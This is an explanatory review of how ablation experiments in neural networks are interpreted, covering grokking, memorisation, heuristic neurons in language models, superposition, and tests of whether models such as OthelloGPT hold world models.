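When performance on a task drops suddenly, a researcher can check whether the whole model uses the removed components by repeating the removals in the same order and measuring related and unrelated tasks, as well as ordinary text prediction. If performance on all of these collapses at the same removal, the components probably serve the whole model. If only the original task fails, they are specific to it. If several related tasks fail, they may perform a shared operation, as Llama's addition neurons do.

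Removing LLaVA's critical language neurons made it fail on plain text as well as on pictures. Removing 17% to 30% of its vision encoder also ruined its descriptions of pictures, but perplexity rose no more than about fourfold, and the model could still write fluently.

The choice of tests matters because scoring can make tasks appear to fail together or separately. Qin and colleagues found that three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks after losing their critical neurons, even on a four-option test where guessing would score 25%. Two of the models were printing strings of backslashes, so they failed every test for the same reason, and their zeros are weak evidence about what knowledge remained.

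Two other models show why text prediction and task accuracy both need measuring:

| Model and removal | Text perplexity | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, 2 super weights | 9.6 to 42,024 | 73% to 61% on science questions |
| Qwen3-8B, 126 neurons | 15.7 to 19.5 | 67–94% to zero on four benchmarks |

In the OLMo test, Subramanian and colleagues compared the perplexities of four fixed answers. The right answer can still have the lowest perplexity when all four have become extremely improbable. Ji and colleagues had the Qwen model write its own answers. A model predicting existing text is given the correct preceding words at each step, whereas a model writing an answer builds on its own mistakes. This may be why the Qwen model could predict existing text but not write answers. An unrelated task should therefore use the same answer format as the original.

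Perplexity is also no substitute for measuring performance on a particular task. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of removing 30% of a model's components. The version with the better perplexity (75 against 140) did worse on the John-and-Mary task, preferring the wrong name by 2.5 logits, compared with 0.7 for the other version.

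Without such a control, it is easy to mistake components the model needs for many tasks for task-specific ones. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that removing the neurons most selective for a model's target task led to collapse at about 10% removal, while removing neurons associated with other material caused a gradual decline even at 35%. The paper takes this as strong evidence for task-specific neurons. But the collapsed models also wrote incoherent text, so the damage probably wasn't confined to the task.

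Specific damage harms one task much more than others. When Li and Subramani removed neuron circuits, the harm to a circuit's own task exceeded the harm to other tasks by 27 to 29 points with zero ablation and 31 to 36 points with mean ablation. The gap may be smaller under zero ablation because zeros also cause some general disruption. Researchers can limit such disruption by keeping components that many tasks use. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes tests of every subset of nine neurons involved in adding the plural "-s", with a separate group of "always on" neurons kept in place.

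A network like OthelloGPT has no unrelated tasks to test, so a researcher could instead fix the suspect component at its average value and see whether play recovers. If it does, the component supplied a constant and no information about the board. The average has to be separate for each position in the sequence, because a single average over generated tokens can't reproduce a value that is in the thousands at the first token of the prompt and close to zero almost everywhere else. This could explain why Ji and colleagues' model still scored zero when they replaced their critical neurons' values with an average over generated tokens, while averaging was harmless in LLaMA2-7B.

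## How do ablation results change during training?

Comparing checkpoints of one network is fairer than comparing two different networks, because the parts, the task and the score stay the same. A change in the ablation results is therefore more likely to reflect a change in method. Small networks often begin by memorising their training examples and only later find a method that works on new ones. The best-known experiments on memorisation found something closer to the opposite of what one would expect if a stored answer is the narrowest kind of heuristic. On that view, the ablation curve should be gentle early in training and steep later.

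### Networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues forced image networks to memorise by shuffling the labels of some or all of their training pictures. No general rule predicts a shuffled label, so a network has to learn, for example, that one particular picture of a frog is labelled "truck". They trained a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. They then zeroed units cumulatively in ten random orders and plotted accuracy on the training pictures, because memorising shuffled labels doesn't help a network classify new pictures. They removed units from every layer of the digit network and filters from the last three layers of the other two.

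The curves all started near 100% accuracy and ended at chance, but networks trained on shuffled labels failed after fewer removals, though the order of the curves didn't always match the number of labels shuffled. Among 200 networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best also withstood removals better than the five that generalised worst.

The proposed explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity. The network's output then depends on more of its units, so a random removal is more likely to hit one of them.

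This is evidence against the idea that memorised pieces degrade gradually, but it doesn't show that the pieces interact. A memorising network may have smaller margins, so that its answers change after fewer removals even if the damage is additive. Morcos and colleagues plotted only accuracy, so their curves can't rule this out.

The result also depends on removing units at random. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that networks not made to memorise were more vulnerable than those that were when researchers removed the directions that account for most of the variation in activations. A network that generalises may have a few crucial directions that removing random units seldom damages much.

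A memorising network's accuracy can also plateau and then fall as units are removed. Morcos and colleagues trained networks to recognise digits with dropout, switching off 10%, 20% or 30% of the units at random during training. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share dropped in training, and then failed quickly. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such a network makes just enough copies of each stored item to survive dropout. A late, sudden fall in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned a world model.

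Researchers also measured the area under one digit network's ablation curve throughout training. The area began to shrink when the test loss and the training loss started to diverge. So the network became more sensitive to ablation as it began to overfit, even though its architecture and data had not changed.

### Grokking

In some small networks, accuracy on the training examples reaches 100% early, while accuracy on unseen examples stays low for a long time and then rises sharply as the network moves from memorising to a general method. Researchers call this grokking.

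Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

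The finished network adds by rotation, much like the Clock algorithm in larger language models. It gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit of roughly

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\},$$

where each $\alpha_k$ is a fixed weight. Every wave peaks at the correct answer, and elsewhere the five mostly cancel. Removing any one of these key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

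Nanda and colleagues then went back to earlier checkpoints and used the same ablations to measure how far the general method had developed. Let $\ell$ be the network's logits, $\ell_{\text{key}}$ the part of them made up of the key frequencies, and $\ell_0$ a constant term. Then

$$\text{restricted loss} = \mathcal{L}(\ell_0 + \ell_{\text{key}}), \qquad \text{excluded loss} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\ell - \ell_{\text{key}}).$$

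The restricted loss is low if the general method works by itself. The excluded loss is low if the network can fit its training examples without that method, and so must have memorised them. The excluded loss minus the ordinary training loss measures the damage from removing the general method.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
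| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, neither the training loss nor the test loss shows that the network is changing. But the excluded loss is rising, which means that the memorised part alone no longer fits the training examples and the network already uses the general method for some of its answers. The general method replaces memorisation gradually, and this is mostly finished before the test accuracy jumps.

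Test accuracy jumps because the leftover memorised part still affects the answers to unseen sums until it shrinks enough for the general method to outweigh it. Suppose the memorised part puts a wrong answer 6 points ahead, while the general method gives the right answer a lead that grows steadily from 0 to 5. The network stays wrong during that growth, but the right answer wins once the memorised part shrinks from 6 to 4. Nanda and colleagues attribute the shrinking to weight decay, a training rule that pushes all weights towards zero and so favours whichever solution needs smaller weights. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

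These measures show which method supplies the answer, but they can't test additivity. The researchers subtract waves from the logits after the network has finished computing them. No later component can respond to the removal, so the contributions to the logits add up by construction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out a limit of progress measures in general, which is that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Here, a temporary method built on other frequencies would count as memorisation.

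### Sparse and dense subnetworks

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) looked for the same transition by removing neurons. The networks received 40 inputs, each +1 or −1, and had to output the product of three of them without being told which three. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples. At each checkpoint, Merrill and colleagues pruned the neurons with the smallest incoming weights to find the smallest set that still reproduced all the network's predictions.

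That set was large before grokking and shrank by orders of magnitude when grokking occurred. In the five finished networks it contained 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. The weights of these neurons were of ordinary size until shortly before the transition, when they grew rapidly while the other neurons' weights decayed. Afterwards, these neurons alone reproduced the full network's predictions, and the remaining neurons agreed with the full network less than before.

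This helps explain why a network that generalises can survive random removals. Removing 100 of the 1,000 neurons at random leaves a given set of eight untouched about 43% of the time, but a researcher who knew which eight to remove could destroy the network's ability by removing only those.

The general method may still be made of separate parts. Three inputs have eight possible combinations, and Merrill and colleagues speculate that the eight-neuron networks use one neuron for each. If so, removing a neuron would leave the network without an answer in one eighth of cases and have no effect on the rest. The damages would be perfectly additive, as with the circles of the Clock algorithm, even though the network solves the whole task. Merrill and colleagues also construct a six-neuron version in which some neurons respond to overlapping combinations, so its ablations would show some interactions.

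Even in the early phase, the dense network seems to have combined stored answers with at least one simple rule. In a separate experiment, a two-layer transformer trained on modular addition got some unseen sums right well before grokking. Its accuracy matched the share of test sums it could solve by swapping the two numbers and looking up the stored answer. On division, where swapping the numbers changes the answer, accuracy before grokking was near zero.

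### Heuristics that accumulate

Larger language models may not go through this kind of replacement. Nikankin and colleagues examined arithmetic in Pythia-6.9B at 13 checkpoints, from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000, to see whether the heuristic neurons had replaced an earlier mechanism.

The heuristic neurons were identified afresh at each checkpoint and compared with those in the finished model. The share of the final heuristic neurons already present rose gradually during training. Throughout, these shared neurons accounted for most of the heuristic neurons' total contribution, averaging 79% per checkpoint. The other heuristics present midway through training mattered less and gradually disappeared.

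They also repeated the removal of neurons matched to each prompt, taking out 5, 10 or 25 per layer. As in the finished model, removing 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. Accuracy should have held up better if another mechanism could answer the prompts without these neurons, so this is fairly good evidence that no such mechanism existed at any checkpoint. There could still have been another mechanism that shares some of these neurons.

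The main weakness is that Nikankin and colleagues began at step 23,000, after the model had completed 16% of its training. They chose this checkpoint because it was the earliest with good arithmetic performance, but they would have missed any earlier memorising phase. Accuracy after the largest removals was near zero at every checkpoint, so those results can't show whether the model became more or less fragile during training.

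### A heuristic core

Training can also build a general method from earlier heuristics. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on ordinary examples by checking whether the two sentences share many words. That shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". BERT reached full accuracy on ordinary examples early in fine-tuning and learned to handle some of the misleading ones much later.

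This delay resembles grokking, so Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether a sparse general subnetwork had replaced a dense one. They pruned the finished model with 12 random seeds at each of two sparsity levels. Nine attention heads survived in every subnetwork, and the same nine were present just before the model began to generalise. Four of them attend to words that appear in both sentences, as the shortcut requires.

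They also measured the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy came within three points of the full model's. Its size stayed about the same during fine-tuning for ordinary examples, but rose steeply for the misleading ones as the model learned to handle them. BERT came to depend on more components as it generalised, the reverse of what Merrill and colleagues saw.

Pruning therefore removes the general behaviour first. With half the components gone, the subnetworks' accuracy on ordinary examples stayed within three points of the full model's, but their accuracy on one type of misleading example ranged from 4% to 50%. With 70% gone, they still got about 75% of ordinary examples right but almost none of the misleading ones. Between these two levels of pruning, accuracy on the misleading examples fell fairly smoothly.

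For most of the word-overlap heads in the core, removing just that head from the full model made the model worse at resisting the shortcut. This result is more surprising, because removing the heads should help if they simply pushed the model toward answering "follows". Removing one head in layer 4 lowered accuracy on the swapped sentences from 86.7% to 45.4%. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that later heads use the overlap signal to detect when it is misleading. A few of the nine heads do behave more like simple pushes toward the wrong answer. Removing one head in layer 10 raised accuracy from 33.0% to 41.1% on sentences such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", from which it doesn't follow that the actor ran.

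The paper describes the damage from removing three of the core heads together as superadditive, but its own results support this only in part:

| Type of example | Accuracy before | Sum of three single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3% | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Subject and object swapped | 86.7% | 75.8 | 83.1 |
| Misleading preposition | 73.5% | 59.9 | 62.4 |
| Clause after "if" | 33.0% | 21.1 | 12.9 |
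| Clause after a verb | 33.4% | 40.9 | 28.7 |

In the last two rows, the joint damage is smaller than the sum of the separate damages. In the final row it had to be, because accuracy can't fall by 40.9 points from 33.4%. When a score has so little room to fall, it is a poor basis for any claim about interactions. Removing core heads together also doesn't test the paper's main idea, that heads outside the core depend on those inside it. Testing that would require removing a core head and a later head, separately and then together, and looking for a negative interaction.

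*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by swapping activations at successive checkpoints. Its transformer had to trace the value of a variable through a short program. It first learned shortcuts tied to particular lines, then kept them and built a general tracing mechanism on top.

Leftover heuristics can be hard to detect. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Some one-layer models classified strings like those in training almost perfectly, but judged an unfamiliar kind of string only by its first bracket. That rule would have failed on half of the negative training examples, so these models must have been suppressing it on familiar inputs. The effects of ablating heads on familiar strings correlated only weakly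 with the effects on unfamiliar ones. An ablation curve drawn on familiar data could therefore miss a heuristic that determines a model's answers on unfamiliar data.

### Curves that change while behaviour does not

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a series of ablation curves for a language model. It examines how Pythia models predict "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The score is the difference between the two verbs' logits.

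At each checkpoint, they ranked the neurons active at the subject by estimated importance and found how many of the top neurons were needed to meet two conditions. Mean-ablating these neurons had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. Giving them their values from the matching sentence with the opposite grammatical number had to shift the preference at least halfway towards the other verb. The number of neurons needed roughly locates the point at which the ablation curve has fallen halfway, with the most important neurons removed first.

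The models learned the task within the first 2% of training. Pythia-1B scored 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end. But the number of neurons needed generally kept falling until about halfway through training, so the early part of the curve became steeper while performance hardly changed. The decline was uneven in Pythia-1B, which needed 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Two of the ten smaller models needed many more neurons again after spikes in their training loss.

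The attention heads also changed. Early in training, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number to the verb, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. In the finished model, mean-ablating that head and just 18 neurons removed 78% of the preference. Yao and colleagues don't know why the circuit shrinks. A steeper curve here may only mean that fewer neurons now do the same job, so it evidently isn't a sign that the model has just acquired an ability.

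*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) comes closest to following an interaction between components through training. On a task involving ambiguous words, removing one attention head from the tiny model Pythia-14M hurt performance early in training, while removing another hurt it later. Removing both hurt it more consistently throughout. The paper suggests that the heads' functions may overlap, which would be consistent with redundancy, but the two heads could also have mattered at different times.

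As of late 2026, no published study appears to plot full ablation curves across a language model's checkpoints, or to track systematically how the interactions between its components change. Related studies each lack something that this would require:

- *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) plots the damage from removing whole groups of neurons over the course of training, which gives one point per group and checkpoint.
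- Li and Subramani removed circuits from checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, but its accuracy was around chance for most of training, so there was little performance to lose.
- Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, found that attention heads in the middle layers of Pythia-1B come to carry more information jointly than separately as training proceeds. They inferred this from the heads' activity, and drew ablation curves only for finished models.

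Modest additions to the Pythia arithmetic experiment would fill part of this gap. Nikankin and colleagues already removed three different numbers of neurons at 13 checkpoints. Recording the margin as well as accuracy, and removing some of the same neurons one at a time, would show whether the damage from removing the heuristics adds up and whether that changes as the heuristics accumulate.

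## Can a smooth curve tell a set of heuristics from a distributed world model?

A smooth ablation curve doesn't show whether a network uses a set of heuristics or a distributed world model, because it is easy to construct a network of each kind with exactly the same curve. Changing the order of removal or measuring every interaction wouldn't distinguish these two networks either, because ablating any set of neurons gives the same result in both. The older dispute over graceful degradation was about which explanation of a smooth decline was more plausible.

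### Two networks with identical damage

Suppose a network drives a robot along a corridor with a charger in the middle, and has to choose between moving east and moving west. The network computes one variable, $x$, which is +1 when the robot is in the western half and −1 when it is in the eastern half. Everything downstream depends on $x$, but no single neuron holds it. Each of 50 neurons carries $x/50$, and a later layer adds up the shares and multiplies the total by 5 to get the lead of "east" over "west". Each removal takes away 2% of the original signal, so after $k$ removals the margin is

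$$5 \times \left(1 - \frac{k}{50}\right) = 5.0 - 0.1k.$$

We can call this the position network. A second network, the rule network, has 50 independent rules of thumb, such as "if the window is in view, move east", and no variable for the robot's position. Each rule that applies adds 0.1 to the score of one answer. When all 50 apply and favour the right answer, the margin after removing $k$ of them is again $5.0 - 0.1k$.

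In both networks, removing any of the $2^{50}$ sets of neurons does damage equal to 0.1 times the size of the set. The two networks therefore have the same Shapley values, and neither has any interactions. The position network is perfectly additive even though it relies entirely on a world model.

A bag of heuristics can also produce a cliff. Suppose the rule network's votes arrive at an early token, and one attention head copies their total to the token where the network gives its answer. Removing that head takes the margin from 5.0 to 0 in one step. If the head and each of the 50 rules are removed one at a time, the drops in the margin add up to 10.0, but removing all of them together lowers it by only 5.0. So the rule network has both a sudden failure and a strong serial dependency, which are supposed to be signs of a shared model.

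Real language models have parts that resemble each case. Kantamneni and Tegmark could erase GPT-J's representation of a number by removing nine directions, although the model used thousands of neurons to do the addition. Nikankin and colleagues describe a few attention heads in Llama that bring the numbers to thousands of neurons that implement heuristics. Without those heads, all of these neurons would presumably fail.

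### How the choice of units changes the curve

The position network declines gradually only because the researcher removes neurons. In the 50-dimensional space of their activations, $x$ lies along a single direction, the unit vector $d = (1, \dots, 1)/\sqrt{50}$. To remove that direction, a researcher replaces the activations $a$ with

$$a' = a - (a \cdot d)\,d.$$

Removing the direction subtracts all 50 shares at once, and the margin drops from 5.0 to 0. In the same network, removing neurons one at a time lowers the margin gradually.

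Neurons are often poor units of analysis because of superposition, in which a network represents more variables than it has neurons. The network gives each variable its own direction, which works as long as only a few variables matter for any one input. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so the variables interfere with one another slightly. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of interpretability research, reports that these directions often form regular polyhedra in small test networks.

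Suppose 50 neurons carry 200 variables, each spread evenly over all the neurons with its own random pattern of plus and minus signs. Removing one neuron reduces every variable's signal by 2%. Removing one variable's direction eliminates that variable's signal and reduces the others by an average of 2%. A researcher would therefore see all 200 abilities decline together when removing neurons, but only one disappear when removing a direction.

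A sharp drop in performance when one direction is removed doesn't prove that a network has a world model either, because every network has such a direction. Ignoring normalisation, the margin between the correct answer and a rival is the dot product of the final vector and the difference between their two columns of the unembedding matrix. Removing the direction of that difference from the final vector makes the margin zero, however the network works. The drop is informative only if the researcher chose the direction for another reason, for example because a probe for the state of a board square found it.

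The rule network's total vote also lies along one direction. If the rules are good, the total will usually agree with $x$, so a probe for the robot's position could succeed on either network. The two networks differ once they have to do something else that depends on position, such as choosing which lights to switch on. If the rule network's later layers use the total vote for this too, the total has become a world model in the sense of Li and colleagues, even though heuristics compute it.

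Another approach is to train networks whose neurons are better units to remove. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes models in which each neuron connects to only a few neurons in the next layer, which OpenAI hopes will make them easier to understand. Removing a neuron from such a model may come closer to removing one variable, but the results may not apply to ordinary dense models.

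### An exact algorithm made of local checks

A commenter on jylin04's *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) objected that an exact algorithm running in parallel would also look like many independent local rules. The commenter's example was a circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps.

People add from right to left because each column may need a carry from the one before. A parallel circuit works out all the carries at once. In decimal terms, a column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to exactly 9. For two random three-digit numbers (allowing leading zeros), three checks determine whether there is a carry into the thousands column:

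| Check | Share of sums it covers | Carry errors if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds add up to 10 or more | 45% | 45% |
| Hundreds add up to 9, tens to 10 or more | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Hundreds and tens each add up to 9, units to 10 or more | 0.45% | 0.45% |

No sum passes more than one check, so the errors from removing each check add up. Removing all three causes errors in 49.95% of sums, exactly the total of the separate figures. Each check is narrow, and removing it causes errors only in the sums it covers. An ablation test would therefore classify this method as a bag of heuristics, even though it is exact.

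Another commenter pointed out that OthelloGPT may largely have to work this way. The natural method is to update the board after each move, for up to 60 moves. But the network finishes computing each board only in its later layers, and the earlier layers can't use that result for the next move. With eight layers, it has to do much of the work in parallel, from partial information about the earlier boards.

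If any collection of local checks counted as an algorithm, the word would mean very little. Complexity theorists avoid this problem with uniform circuit families. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so adding numbers of any length requires a family of circuits, one for each length. Without further restrictions, the circuits don't need to have anything in common, and each could just contain a list of answers. Such a family could even solve a version of the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops), which no single program can solve. A family is uniform if one program can generate all its circuits. The carry circuits are uniform because the same rule describes the checks for numbers of any length. The commenter suggested that OthelloGPT's heuristics might also amount to an algorithm if a short description could generate them all.

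### Description length and generalisation

Uniformity can't settle the question for a trained network, because one network is only one circuit, and some program can always print it. But one can still ask how long that program has to be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(s) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : p \text{ outputs } s\}.$$

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* argues that the models which compress their data best should generalise best. A long list of unrelated rules has no short description, and there is little reason to expect it to work on cases outside the list.

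By this standard, the two halves of OthelloGPT's computation may differ. The patterns that make a move legal have a very short description. Each starts at any square, runs in one of the eight directions across one or more opposing discs, and stops at one of the player's own. This gives exactly 1,036 patterns on an 8×8 board, the number in the report, and 2,256 on a 10×10 board. Neurons that detect these patterns could therefore be parts of an exact algorithm.

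The rules for working out who owns each disc look less like one. Unlike the carry checks, which are never wrong, the rule about A4, B4 and C4 sometimes fails, and jylin04 reports that it doesn't hold in other parts of the board. If each region has its own fallible rule, the shortest description may not be much shorter than the full list of rules.

Unusual positions on the ordinary board are a fairer test of OthelloGPT than a 10×10 board, since it has no tokens for the extra squares and would fail there whatever method it had learned. Rules fitted to common positions should fail more often on unusual ones, while rules that follow from one description should work equally well on both.

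Description length is hard to use in practice. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum post that defends the heuristics view, concedes that a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce almost anything. It also warns that researchers will find more evidence for simple heuristics because they are easier to recover than complex structures. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* gives a reason to expect heuristics anyway, which is that training improves whatever already works and so favours combinations of shallow circuits over a simpler algorithm that is harder to learn in pieces.

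### Tests to combine with the curve

Four other tests can help distinguish separate rules from a shared world model:

| Test | Separate rules predict | A shared world model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Compare damage on inputs a rule covers and on other inputs | Damage mainly where the rule applies | Damage wherever the variable matters |
| Measure interactions in logits, between two fixed answers | Little interaction between rules | Serial dependency between the parts that compute the state and the parts that use it, on several tasks |
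| Remove the parts that compute the state, then write the correct state back in | Little recovery | Nearly full recovery |
| Change the task but not the world behind it | Failure where the old rules no longer fit | Continued success, or quick learning |

Comparing the effects of a removal across inputs distinguishes the two constructed networks, as long as some of the rules don't apply to some of the questions. Removing the window rule has no effect when no window is in view, whereas removing a neuron from the position network removes 2% of the signal whatever the input.

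A world model with local parts can still show selective damage. Li and colleagues mention the place cells in a rat's brain, which fire when the animal is in a particular place. Destroying one might affect navigation only near that place, although the cells together form a map. Some selectivity is also guaranteed when researchers label neurons by the inputs that activate them, because zeroing a neuron that is already at zero changes nothing. A better test is to use the label to predict which new inputs the network will do worse on, and by how much.

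Interactions are less useful for telling the two constructed networks apart. The interaction is −0.1 both between each rule and the head that copies the votes, and between each neuron in the position network and the layer that adds up the shares. To tell the networks apart, a researcher would need to check whether the same neurons show such dependencies on several tasks. Self-repair can also create interactions between otherwise separate rules, while some compiled programs show no interaction between a component and its bypass.

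Editing the board state inside the network tests more directly whether the network uses it. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, confirmed that such edits change OthelloGPT's choice of moves. A researcher could combine this with ablation by removing the neurons that compute who owns square B4, then writing the correct owner back into the residual stream. If play recovers, those neurons mattered only through the board state. If it doesn't, they also affected the moves by another route.

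A bag of heuristics that computes the board state would pass this test too, so recovery shows that the network uses that state but not how the network computes it. The edit can also fail because it is too weak or in the wrong layer, and it can succeed for the wrong reason if it activates one of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues described.

### Detours in Manhattan

Changing the task is a way to test what a network can do with its knowledge without having to look inside it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why success on the original task isn't enough to show that a network has a world model. One example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board,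 makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random walks. All three almost always chose a legal next turn, and a linear probe could recover the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time.

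The researchers next gave the network two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether it allowed the same continuations after both. A network with a consistent map should, because the streets ahead don't depend on how the driver arrived. They also forced the networks to take random detours, with a fixed probability at each turn, and counted how often the whole route was still valid.

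| Training routes | Consistency score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

(A perfect map would score 1.00 for consistency.)

The steep fall in the first row is partly an effect of scoring whole routes. That network's training routes averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, a journey of that length has a 68% chance of avoiding detours altogether, which is almost the same as the network's success rate. A single detour was apparently enough to make most journeys fail, which is strong evidence that the network couldn't use a map to find a new route.

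The consistency score is weaker evidence about the networks trained on shortest routes. Most legal turns never occur in their training data, so even a network with a perfect map might give those turns almost no probability. The detour test avoids this problem because any valid route counts, but it also tests the network in situations unlike its training. The random-walk network handled detours much better, but the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets. Adding random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

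Training data made a similar difference in Othello. With detours, the network trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

Passing such tests doesn't prove that a network has a world model. Li and colleagues give the example of a look-up table for tic-tac-toe, which would never make a mistake even though it has no world model.

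### Learning a new task from a few examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what networks learn from a little training on a new task. A network with a world model should tend to learn functions of the state, so it should give the same answer for two inputs with the same state. A network with separate rules may give different answers for those inputs, or treat different states as the same if they didn't need different predictions in the original task.

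They first trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

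Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics. It clearly failed to learn the force, but the five formulas are weak evidence of five separate rules, because a formula search on poor predictions could easily give a different result each time. The comparison may also be unfair, because even a model that applied Newton's laws perfectly might have been unable to work out some of the masses. A planet's path reveals its mass mainly through the slight movement it causes in its sun. Jupiter moves our sun by about 0.005 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), but the transformer's coordinates were rounded to steps of about 0.014.

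The Othello results don't have this problem, because the list of moves fully determines the board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for producing the same output for games that had reached the same board. A network with the same architecture but no Othello training scored 0.71. For distinguishing different boards, the trained network scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. Learning to predict moves had evidently not led the transformer to use the board as its default basis for new tasks.

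Networks of all five types tested tended to confuse different boards that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one of these networks to output the whole board, it often produced a board that had some squares wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one, which was enough for its original task.

These results don't contradict the probing and editing experiments on OthelloGPT. A network can use the board to choose its moves even if further training relies on something easier to learn from. The paper's networks may also differ from OthelloGPT in skill. OthelloGPT almost never chooses an illegal move, while the paper gives its networks' rate of legal moves as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another. Running the ablations, the edits and the new tasks on the same network would remove that uncertainty.
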